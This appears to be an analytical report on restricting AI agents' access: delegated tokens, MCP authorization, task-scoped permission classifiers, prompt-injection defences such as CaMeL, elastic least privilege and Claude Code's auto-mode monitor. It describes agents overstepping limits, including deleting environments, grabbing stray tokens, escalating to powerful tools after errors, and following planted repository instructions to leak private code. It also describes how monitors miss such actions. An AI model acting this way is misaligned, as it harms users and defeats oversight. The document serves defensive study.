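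An advantage of Nadella's approach is that deployers can follow it without knowing how reliable the agent is, which they usually can't measure. He also writes that a model provider's assurances do not relieve the companies using the model of responsibility. This position is convenient for Microsoft, which sells both AI models and access controls. He concludes that the most trustworthy system is the one that requires the least trust in the model, but he does not account for the work that restrictions would block.

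An agent should probably have less access than an employee doing the same job. An employee who oversteps risks dismissal or prosecution, and usually works slowly enough for a colleague to notice. An agent faces neither penalty and can issue hundreds of commands in a minute.

An agent with its own account can have narrower permissions than the engineer who starts it. AWS could have denied Kiro the right to delete live environments while still letting its engineers do so. The log would also record which commands came from the agent, and a security team could disable the agent's account without affecting anyone else's.

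An agent that serves many people can give one user access meant for another. If 50 employees share an assistant that answers questions about company records, its account needs enough access to serve all of them, including the payroll manager. A sales clerk can then ask it for everyone's salary. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, and the payroll system's log shows only the assistant, not the clerk.

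Someone also has to create each separate account, choose its role, and close it when the agent is no longer in use. A shared account for 200 copies of an agent takes less work to maintain than 200 separate ones, but disabling it stops all 200 copies.

### Naming both in one token

A third arrangement gives the service both names. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, an IETF standard from 2020, set out a procedure called token exchange. They distinguish impersonation, in which the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the person, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the person's representative. Delegation works like this:

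1. The engineer signs in, and the agent's runtime receives a token that identifies the engineer. The agent has another token that identifies it.
2. The runtime sends both to an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and states which service it wants to use and with what scope.
3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and applies the company's policy. The engineer's token can include a field, `may_act`, that names who may act for the engineer.
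4. If the policy allows it, the authorisation server issues a new token with an expiry time.
5. The runtime sends the new token to the service with its request, and the service can log both names.

A token for reading cost reports might contain the following:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "aud": "https://costs.example.com",
  "scope": "reports:read",
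  "exp": 1765800060
}
```

Here `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, `act` is the agent, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

The company can set a policy that limits each token to what both the person and the agent may do. The shared assistant could then read salaries when acting for the payroll manager but not when acting for the clerk. The standard does not require such a policy, so if nobody at AWS had set separate limits for Kiro, an authorisation server could have copied the engineer's excess permissions into the new token. Including the agent's token is also optional, and an exchange without it produces impersonation, so the log may again show only the person.

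When one agent passes work to another, the new token can list both in order. The service has to base its decision on the person and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents only as a record. An investigator can therefore trace the request later, but the service cannot refuse it on the grounds that an untrusted agent handled it two steps earlier.

Revoking an agent's access depends mostly on short token lifetimes, because cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel tokens made from it. The company stops issuing new tokens and waits for the old ones to expire, which takes a minute in one of the standard's examples and an hour in another. With one-minute tokens, the company can stop an agent quickly without affecting the engineer's login, but the agents must keep renewing them. If 200 agents each renew one token every minute, the authorisation server handles 288,000 exchanges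 a day. If that server fails, all the agents soon stop working.

### The current Model Context Protocol rules

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. As of July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client (the software that connects the agent to a tool's server) to request each token for one named server, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding the client's token to another service. The server must obtain a separate token for that service, so a token intended for the ticketing system should not give access to payroll.

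But authorisation under MCP is optional. Under its rules, tools that communicate with the client through a direct local channel should take credentials from their environment, which in practice can mean the user's own login. Permissions can also grow easily, because when a server refuses a request for lack of permission, a client acting for a user should normally ask for a token that covers the old scopes plus the new ones. Even if the user approves each addition, the agent keeps access it needed for only one step, much as NIST found with employees.

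The core MCP rules do not include RFC 8693. They forbid a server from forwarding a token but do not specify how it should show another service whom it is acting for, and tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) says every company integration is "currently improvising" on this. An MCP extension, stable since 18 June 2026 according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026), fills part of the gap. The client uses RFC 8693 to exchange an employee's sign-in for a short-lived signed statement from the company's identity provider, the system that manages logins. According to WorkOS, the statement certifies that the user may let the client reach a particular server with particular scopes, and the client then exchanges it for an access token. Administrators can set the policy in one place instead of depending on each employee to read a consent screen.

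The format of that statement comes from *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF draft that is not yet a standard. Companies also rely on their own conventions to record the agent's part, so *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes separate fields for the client software, the person who gave the authority and the agent using it.

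The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, warns that building token exchange into every agent and internal tool "quickly becomes expensive and fragile". For an agent that does one job for one team, a separate account with a narrow role probably gives most of the benefit with much less work. Token exchange is easier to justify for an agent that serves many people with different permissions.

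## Permissions fitted to each task: an experiment and a proposal

Before a server can issue a narrow token for a task, something has to work out which permissions the task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small AI model could identify them from the wording of the task alone, and counted the unnecessary permissions it granted and the necessary ones it withheld.

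### Three checks on each permission

The experiment used 600 short descriptions of office tasks at TechCorp, an invented company with six departments. An AI model wrote the descriptions and labelled each one with the fewest permissions the task needed. An independent expert's labels agreed almost completely with the model's.

The 15 permissions include reading a database, making web requests and emailing people outside the company. Noyan gives the four riskiest permissions 3 points each, the next eight 2 points each and the last three 1 point each. An agent that holds all 15 has a risk-weighted exposure of 31 points.

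The agent gets a permission only if it passes three checks:

1. The role limit, a fixed list for each department, includes the permission.
2. A task classifier, which reads the description, predicts that the task needs it.
3. No prohibition removes it. The prohibitions break up pairs of permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading a database and making web requests.

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with 355 million parameters. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks, in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100. The classifier reads only the task description, before the agent starts, so text planted in an email that the agent opens later cannot widen the agent's permissions, although text planted in the description itself could.

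An agent that holds all 15 permissions has 31 points of exposure. Role limits alone cut the average test task's exposure to 22.35 points, a reduction of 27.9%. Adding the classifier cut it to 4.85 points, a total reduction of 84.4%. A role sized to a whole job therefore seems to give an agent several times the access that one task needs.

The 84.4% is easy to misread, because it counts every removed permission, including those the task needed. An agent with no permissions at all would score 100%. Noyan's other figures imply that a perfect classifier would have scored at most about 86%. (The classifier's grants averaged 4.89 points per task, of which 0.53 were unnecessary, so the tasks needed at least 4.36 of the 31.)

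Almost all of the reduction came from the classifier, which scored 84.2% without role limits. The role limits removed only two further permissions, and the tasks needed both. Role limits would matter more if someone had tampered with the description to make the classifier grant too much.

### The price of each further restriction

The RoBERTa classifier withheld at least one necessary permission on 21% of the test tasks, or 23% when the role limits also applied. In a real company, each of those tasks would fail or wait for someone to approve the missing permission. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, with six worked examples in its instructions. It withheld necessary permissions on 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones on 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa.

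Both models give a confidence for each permission, and a cutoff turns that number into a yes or no. With cutoffs of 0.8/0.6/0.4, for example, the classifier grants one of the riskiest permissions only if it is at least 80% confident, a middling one at 60% and a low-risk one at 40%. Higher cutoffs mean fewer over-grants and more under-grants. Noyan measured six settings for each model, and these five show the range:

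| Classifier and cutoffs | Tasks missing a needed permission | Unneeded exposure per task (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 10% | 2.88 | 0.697 |
| Haiku, 0.7/0.5/0.3 | 11% | 1.12 | 0.842 |
| Haiku, 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 14% | 0.91 | 0.865 |
| RoBERTa, 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 21% | 0.53 | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa, 0.8 throughout | 27% | 0.42 | 0.941 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the types of permission.

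The table shows the measured trade-off between damage and lost work. Over 100 tasks, moving from the first row to the second blocks one more task and removes 176 points of unneeded exposure. For each extra blocked task, moving to the third row removes 7 points, moving to the fourth removes about 5, and the last step removes fewer than 2.

If a blocked task costs $30, the figure invented earlier, the first step costs about 17 cents per point of needless exposure removed and the last about $16. A deployer willing to pay $10 to avoid a point should stop at the fourth row. Nobody has a good way to decide how much avoiding a point is worth, since that depends on how often the agent misuses its permissions, and a point from permission to read a database may not be worth the same as a point from permission to send email.

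Before the experiment, Noyan decided that the system should be allowed to block real work only if it under-granted on fewer than 10% of tasks and had a precision of at least 0.90. None of the 12 settings met the first condition. Even Haiku's loosest setting under-granted on exactly 10% of tasks, and it granted many unneeded permissions. A variant that used a fixed list of approved recipients for outside email cut RoBERTa's under-grants to 18%, still well above the limit.

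Noyan suggests that the permissions are too coarse for any classifier to do much better. The permission to read a database covers both harmless and confidential records, and it alone accounts for a quarter of the over-grants. Coarse permissions explain the over-grants well, but they explain less about the under-grants, where the system missed its standard. Noyan found those spread almost evenly over 12 permissions. Splitting permissions more finely could even make the under-grants worse, because the classifier would have to predict more permissions correctly for each task.

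### Labels in place of completed work

No agent carried out any of the 600 tasks. A task counts as handled if the granted permissions include all those on its label. A real agent might need fewer permissions if it found another way to do the task, or it might discover partway through that it needs one the label omits.

The sample is also small. With 100 test tasks, an under-grant rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 30%, and Haiku's rate of 11% is compatible with one from about 6% to 19%. The classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, so its performance on a new department, let alone at another company, is unknown. Every description was of legitimate work, so the experiment measured how much access an attacker would find but did not test whether an attacker could manipulate the classifier into granting more.

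One way to avoid the guessing is to wait for the agent's plan and calculate permissions from that. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a program that takes the permission scopes services such as Gmail and Slack already publish and finds the smallest set covering the planned tool calls. When language models chose the set instead, proprietary models found the smallest one 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%.

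The calculation is exact, but the agent supplies the plan, and a manipulated agent can submit one that requires more permissions than the task needs. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the user approve new permissions. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60% by type of user. User approval offers little protection if users approve almost everything, as the next section discusses.

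### Removing an action or attaching a condition to it

Whether a permission is excessive often depends on what the user asked for. Permission to send a report to an outside address is appropriate when the user wants it sent, but excessive when the user only wants to read it. A company that fixes permissions in advance has to either allow sending in both cases or block it in both.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the written skills that many agents use, looking for actions that a user's request did not authorise or need. To test whether a task needed an action, they ran the task with and without it. They found unauthorised or unneeded actions in 6,590 of 68,312 publicly available skills. The instructions in one skill for tracking periods of focused work included collecting the computer's network settings and command history and sending them out, even if the user had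 only asked for a chart.

They then repaired a smaller set of skills. When they deleted the excessive actions, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked. All 249 worked when they instead kept each action but added a condition that the agent take it only when the request calls for it. They appear to have developed the conditions using these same 249 tasks, so requests worded differently might fare somewhat worse, but the gap is too large for this to explain much of it.

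The conditional version let through 54 of the 472 excessive actions that the original skills had triggered. Much of the restriction is a sentence in the skill's instructions, and Wu and colleagues report that agents sometimes missed it among the surrounding text. A credential that covered the action only for suitable tasks would be harder to ignore. But something would then have to judge which tasks are suitable, and Noyan's classifier got that wrong on about a fifth of tasks, counting only one of the two kinds of error.

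### How much work the CaMeL defence costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the design of CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection that enforces its restrictions in ordinary code. One model plans the work and writes a program for it without reading untrusted material directly. A second model reads the emails and web pages, but it cannot call tools and can only return values, such as a date or a name. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and refuses, for example, to send private data to an address taken from a stranger's email.

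Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office files, Slack, banking and travel, where they can plant attacks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran it on 15 open models. When not under attack, the agents completed 59.4% of the tasks without any defence and 24.9% with CaMeL. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 out of 13,935 attempts.

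Progent, a milder defence in which the agent's own model writes a policy for each task, gave intermediate results, with 43.8% of tasks completed and 676 successful attacks. Like Noyan's grants, its policies allowed too much in some cases and too little in others. They let attacks through and also blocked between 25% and 77% of the agents' attempted changes during attacks, depending on the model.

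CaMeL would probably reduce task completion by less with stronger models. Thirteen of the 15 models tested had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and many could not reliably write a program that ran. On one model, 68% of attempts produced no working program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that the planning model has to write the program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs documentation of the output format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out. Writing that documentation is a modest, one-time job for a deployer.

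Even so, the restrictions themselves seem to stop the agent from completing many tasks. Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with and without its policy checks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent had to write programs in both versions, and turning the checks on halved the share of tasks completed. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a completion rate of 30% with CaMeL and no successful attacks. CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds on 200 AgentDojo cases, against 6.3 seconds without a defence.

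The earlier formula shows when that loss might be worth accepting. Losing 34.5 tasks in every 100, at $30 each, costs $10.35 per task. If a successful attack costs $50,000, CaMeL would pay for itself on the models Xu and colleagues tested once more than about 1 task in 800 contained an attack like those in the benchmark. An agent that reads messages from the public might well encounter that many. An agent that reads only a company's own stock records almost certainly would not, and its deployer would give up over half of the agent's work for very little.

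### Private data, untrusted input and outside communication

An approach that takes less work is to forbid only the combinations of permissions that let an attacker steal data. The programmer Simon Willison named the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private data and send it away. If any one is missing, that attack fails. Meta turned this into a "Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of the three in one session. Meta's version expands the third to include any ability to change things outside.

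*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. An instruction in a public repository (a project's folder of code) led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's permissions were each useful for some task, but an access token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the theft.

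Noyan's three prohibitions follow the same principle. The first bars agents that can read a database from making web requests, except in the data analysis department, whose written policy allows it. The second bars agents that can read a database from using outside email, with exceptions for four departments. The third bars agents that can read uploaded files from making web requests.

These rules had no effect on the classifier's output, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and not at all in the other three. They also blocked 6% of the engineering department's legitimate tasks, 22% of the security department's and 31% of the data analysts'.

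Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules blocked them only because a department's role contained both permissions, so the agent lost one even if it was not going to use the other. Noyan suggests letting the agent hold both and refusing the second only after it has used the first. That should prevent nearly all of these blocks, but nobody has tested it on a running agent.

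Rules of this kind can also miss a forbidden combination of permissions when it is spread over several agents. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and send email to outsiders. Neither agent holds a forbidden combination, but together they can leak the records. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes mapping these links and reviewing the permissions of each connected group as a whole. Two agents count as connected if one can write something the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel gives no data to support the theory, and in a company whose agents all share a few folders, the map could flag almost everything.

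### Agents that pick the more powerful tool

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses within those limits. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) report that 6 of 11 AI agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. This figure is widely repeated, and Parkinson and colleagues use it to motivate their proposal.

The experiment used 544 scenarios, each with one task and six simulated tools. All six tools could complete the task, but three were more powerful than the ordinary ones because they had wider access or skipped safeguards. To change one employee's manager, for instance, the agent could use the ordinary personnel form or write directly to the company's database. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error. An agent failed a scenario if, within five turns, it used a powerful tool before it had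 tried all the ordinary ones.

The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made agents much more likely to escalate. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool as its first step in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also found its stray token after an error. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration without errors may therefore behave worse when company systems are timing out.

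Developers can train agents to prefer weaker tools, but general safety training does not seem to be enough. After such training, two small models refused far more harmful requests, but one chose powerful tools only slightly less often and the other chose them more often, its rate rising from 50.4% to 60.7%. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B specifically to prefer the weaker tool, its rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and it did almost as well as before on tests of general ability. That is a large improvement, but a deployer would still want to withhold dangerous tools from an agent that misuses them in about a quarter of such cases.

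### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026. Under "elastic least privilege", an agent starts with few permissions, borrows more when it needs them and pays for the time it holds them. The part of the system that issues credentials, called the issuer, applies five kinds of limit:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent always holds, free of charge.
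- The envelope is the most that the agent's owner allows it to borrow.
- The ceiling is a list of forbidden combinations, such as the three parts of the lethal trifecta, which no payment can buy.
- Each borrowed permission has a lease and returns to the issuer when the lease ends. In the proposal's example, permission to read lasts up to 60 minutes and permission to write up to 20.
- The charges come out of a budget that refills slowly. When it reaches zero, the issuer takes back everything the agent has borrowed.

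The ceiling depends on every permission the agent has held during the session, not just those it holds now. An agent that has read private data may still have that data in its context after it gives up permission to read it, so giving up the permission does not make it safe for the agent to publish again.

The charge per minute for everything an agent has borrowed is

**ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)**

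Here w is the power of each permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s reflects how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If the agent has touched a share φ of the combination, then s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ). Touching one of the three parts of the trifecta makes s 1.5, and touching two makes it 3. Touching the third would make s infinite, so the issuer refuses the request.

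The issuer shows these prices, and the current charge for unused permissions, to the agent's planner, the component that chooses the next action. The planner can return a permission early to stop the charge. Security researchers have proposed similar prices for human employees since 2004. The designers of one such scheme worried that budget decisions would burden its users. That burden is less of a concern for a program, which can compare prices at every step without fatigue.

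### Fixing a build for 93 units or 240

The main example is a coding agent that has to repair a failing build in a public repository, where the code no longer compiles or passes its automatic checks. The agent's baseline lets it read public bug reports, which strangers can write, so the session starts with one part of the trifecta and s is 1.5.

The agent first borrows permission to read the code. The charge is 1.5 × 1, or 1.5 units a minute, so the 6 minutes it spends finding the fault come to 9 units. It then borrows permission to write. Writing to a public repository counts as outside communication, so s rises to 3, and the recent read request raises h for the new permission to about 1.22. The charge is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. After another 6 minutes the agent has uploaded the fix and returns both permissions, for a total charge of about 93 units.

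If the agent had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, its rate would have been 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute, for a total of 240. Most of the difference comes from returning the permissions promptly. If it had borrowed both at the start but returned them after 12 minutes, the total would have been 144, so asking late saves another 51 units.

The budget in this example holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent could easily use the 240 units and doesn't have to choose the plan that uses fewer. It saves units only if the planner considers how many each plan uses, and nothing built into a language model makes it do this.

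Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of this later the same month. They reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, adding a note after each tool's description that rated its power from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate of choosing a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. The model usually tried every ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, even though retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked.

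The notes had a larger effect when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after errors. Qwen3.5-397B then completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools with or without the notes, but it completed only about 20% of scenarios in the basic version. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Many deployers would be happy with that behaviour, but it means that a low rate of over-privileged choices can partly reflect unfinished tasks.

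These tests did not include leases, a budget or a ceiling, so the full proposal remains untested. The proposal's example is a simulation, with prices chosen to make the behaviour visible.

### Exposure, harm and credentials outside the system

In a second example, the planner ignores the charges for access. The same user owns 48 private repositories, and a public bug report contains a planted instruction to collect their code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository a minute. Its charge climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and its remaining budget does not cover a ninth repository. The owner then gets one request for access to 22 private repositories from an agent assigned to summarise bug reports. When the budget runs out, the issuer revokes access to the eight borrowed repositories, which the agent has held for 11 to 18 minutes each.

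By then the agent has had plenty of time to read all eight. The ceiling is what prevents the theft. Once the agent has borrowed access to private data, the ceiling refuses each attempt to write to a public repository. That protection depends on correct labels. If someone has wrongly labelled a tool as having no outside connection, the agent can send the code out through it.

The budget guarantees a limit on exposure, defined as the power of the borrowed permissions multiplied by the minutes the agent holds them. Over any period, exposure cannot exceed the starting budget plus any refills and anything the owner adds, apart from a small excess while the issuer is withdrawing access. In the example, if the owner adds nothing, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900.

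A limit on exposure does not limit harm in the same way. Ten seconds of write access to a public repository uses only about 1.5 units of the budget, but an agent can ruin a lot of work in that time. Reading a single private repository uses about 3 units a minute, which is less than the refill rate, so an agent could keep that access all day by renewing the lease, even if the repository contains the company's most valuable code. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that owners forbid irreversible actions outright or require approval for each one.

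The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read private code can't move part of it into a public project in the same session, even if the owner wants it to. The owner would have to approve an exception, or have a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a new session.

All of the guarantees assume that the agent can act only through credentials that the issuer manages. The issuer can't charge for a permission it has no record of, cancel it when a lease ends or count it towards a forbidden combination. An agent that finds a stray key, as happened at PocketOS, is outside the system. A deployer would have to find and remove such keys before the guarantees could hold.

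## From approval prompts to automated checks: Claude Code, 2026

The schemes in the previous section limit what an agent can access. A company can also leave access broad and try to stop dangerous actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long relied on approval prompts to do this. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

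### Prompts, a sandbox or no checks

Claude Code originally offered three ways to work. By default, the agent could read files but had to ask before changing anything or running most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*.

The second option was a sandbox, a set of limits that the computer's operating system enforces on every command the agent runs and on any script that command starts. The agent can change files only in the project's folder, and its network connections all go through a separate program outside the sandbox, which allows only approved addresses. Neither limit works well alone, because an agent with an open network connection could send out login keys it finds on the disk, and an agent free to edit any file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Commands run without prompts inside these limits, and Anthropic's own staff saw 84% fewer prompts.

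Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't check how an approved connection is used. If the user lets the agent contact a hosting company, the sandbox will allow requests to delete databases as well as requests to list them.

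The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub credential outside the sandbox. A separate program checks that the agent is sending code to the right branch (a parallel version of the project) and then adds the credential, so the agent never holds a credential it could use for something else.

The third option was to start the program with the setting `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turned the prompts off.

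### How people treated the prompts

Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the requests it gets. An approval rate can't show whether the few refusals fall on the dangerous requests, which is what matters.

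Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions, so they can evidently be selective, although a plan is also easier to disagree with and some of those rejections must be matters of taste. By June, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command starting with `python` or `node`, which run programs, so the agent could do almost anything by writing a program to do it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off entirely.

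Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits among Codex users inside OpenAI. One person's configuration file pre-approved a command that launches another copy of Codex with no restrictions. Like the employees NIST found borrowing colleagues' accounts, these programmers were getting around a restriction that interrupted them too often. A strict setting can therefore protect a deployer less than a looser one if people switch the strict one off.

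### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as an optional preview. A classifier, in this case a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, takes the user's place. The March design worked like this:

1. Claude Code checks the action against the user's own rules and a fixed list of safe tools, which can read or search files but not change anything. Matching actions run immediately. Auto mode sets aside any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs.
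2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can normally reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If that answer is to block, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Only a second decision to block stops the action. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower one runs rarely.
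5. The agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer way forward without working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier round, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removed the tool results because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. (A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent if they look like an attack.)

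This sometimes leaves the classifier without a fact it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic tried supplying the explanations and tool results, and the classifier did worse on overstepping actions. When it received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

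More than 20 standing rules list actions to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that hits a login error and searches configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent did almost exactly this a month later, though it was running in Cursor, where Claude Code's checks did not apply.

Much of the classifier's task is to determine what the user has agreed to. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting the shared copies on a server, because the user may have meant only the local ones. According to Anthropic's current documentation, saying "you can force-push" (overwrite a branch's shared history) doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch.

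The classifier enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", so an instruction like Lemkin's code freeze has more force than it had at Replit. But the classifier rereads those limits from the conversation each time, and they may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. For a firm guarantee, the documentation recommends a deny rule, which the program applies without using a model.

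### What the second check gains and loses

In March, Anthropic reported the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff) | Overstepping missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
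| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check makes long unattended sessions possible. With the first check alone, a session would reach its 20th mistaken block and go back to asking the user after about 235 harmless calls, compared with about 5,000 with both checks. But the second check can only release actions that the first one stopped, and some of those are dangerous. Adding it raised the share of real overstepping actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, or about 9 of the 52.

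In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes submitted for review) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

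With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed.

Even with a 17% miss rate, auto mode cuts the number of destructive actions to about a sixth. In the opening section's invented example, broad access was worthwhile only below 1 destructive error in 82,500 tasks. Auto mode would reduce a rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 59,000, which is still too high. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running with no checks, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been reading every prompt with care.

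### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The August announcement tried to measure how carefully people do read. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment set up for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.)

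The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
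| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but just 5% of the 116 that it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. Presumably some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models, though Anthropic has not published the commands.

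Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. People usually call this decline approval fatigue. It explains only part of why testers approved dangerous commands, because those who had seen few prompts still approved roughly five in six. Either they weren't reading the prompts from the start or they didn't recognise the danger, and showing them fewer prompts would not have helped them recognise it.

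However, the testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose by approving. A programmer reviewing a prompt about their own live database might do much better, but the experiment can't show how much.

The test may also have suited auto mode, because a command swapped into a session will often have little to do with the user's request, and the classifier's main job is to compare actions with requests. Real overstepping tends to look like a sensible way to finish the task. The count also included only dangerous commands, so a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. The only figure for mistaken blocks is still the one from March, which comes from different data.

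These objections probably narrow the gap but don't close it, since people would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

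### Flagged sessions and code submissions

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

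These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If its safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, these percentages would give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If they had flagged the same number in each mode, auto mode would be much better.

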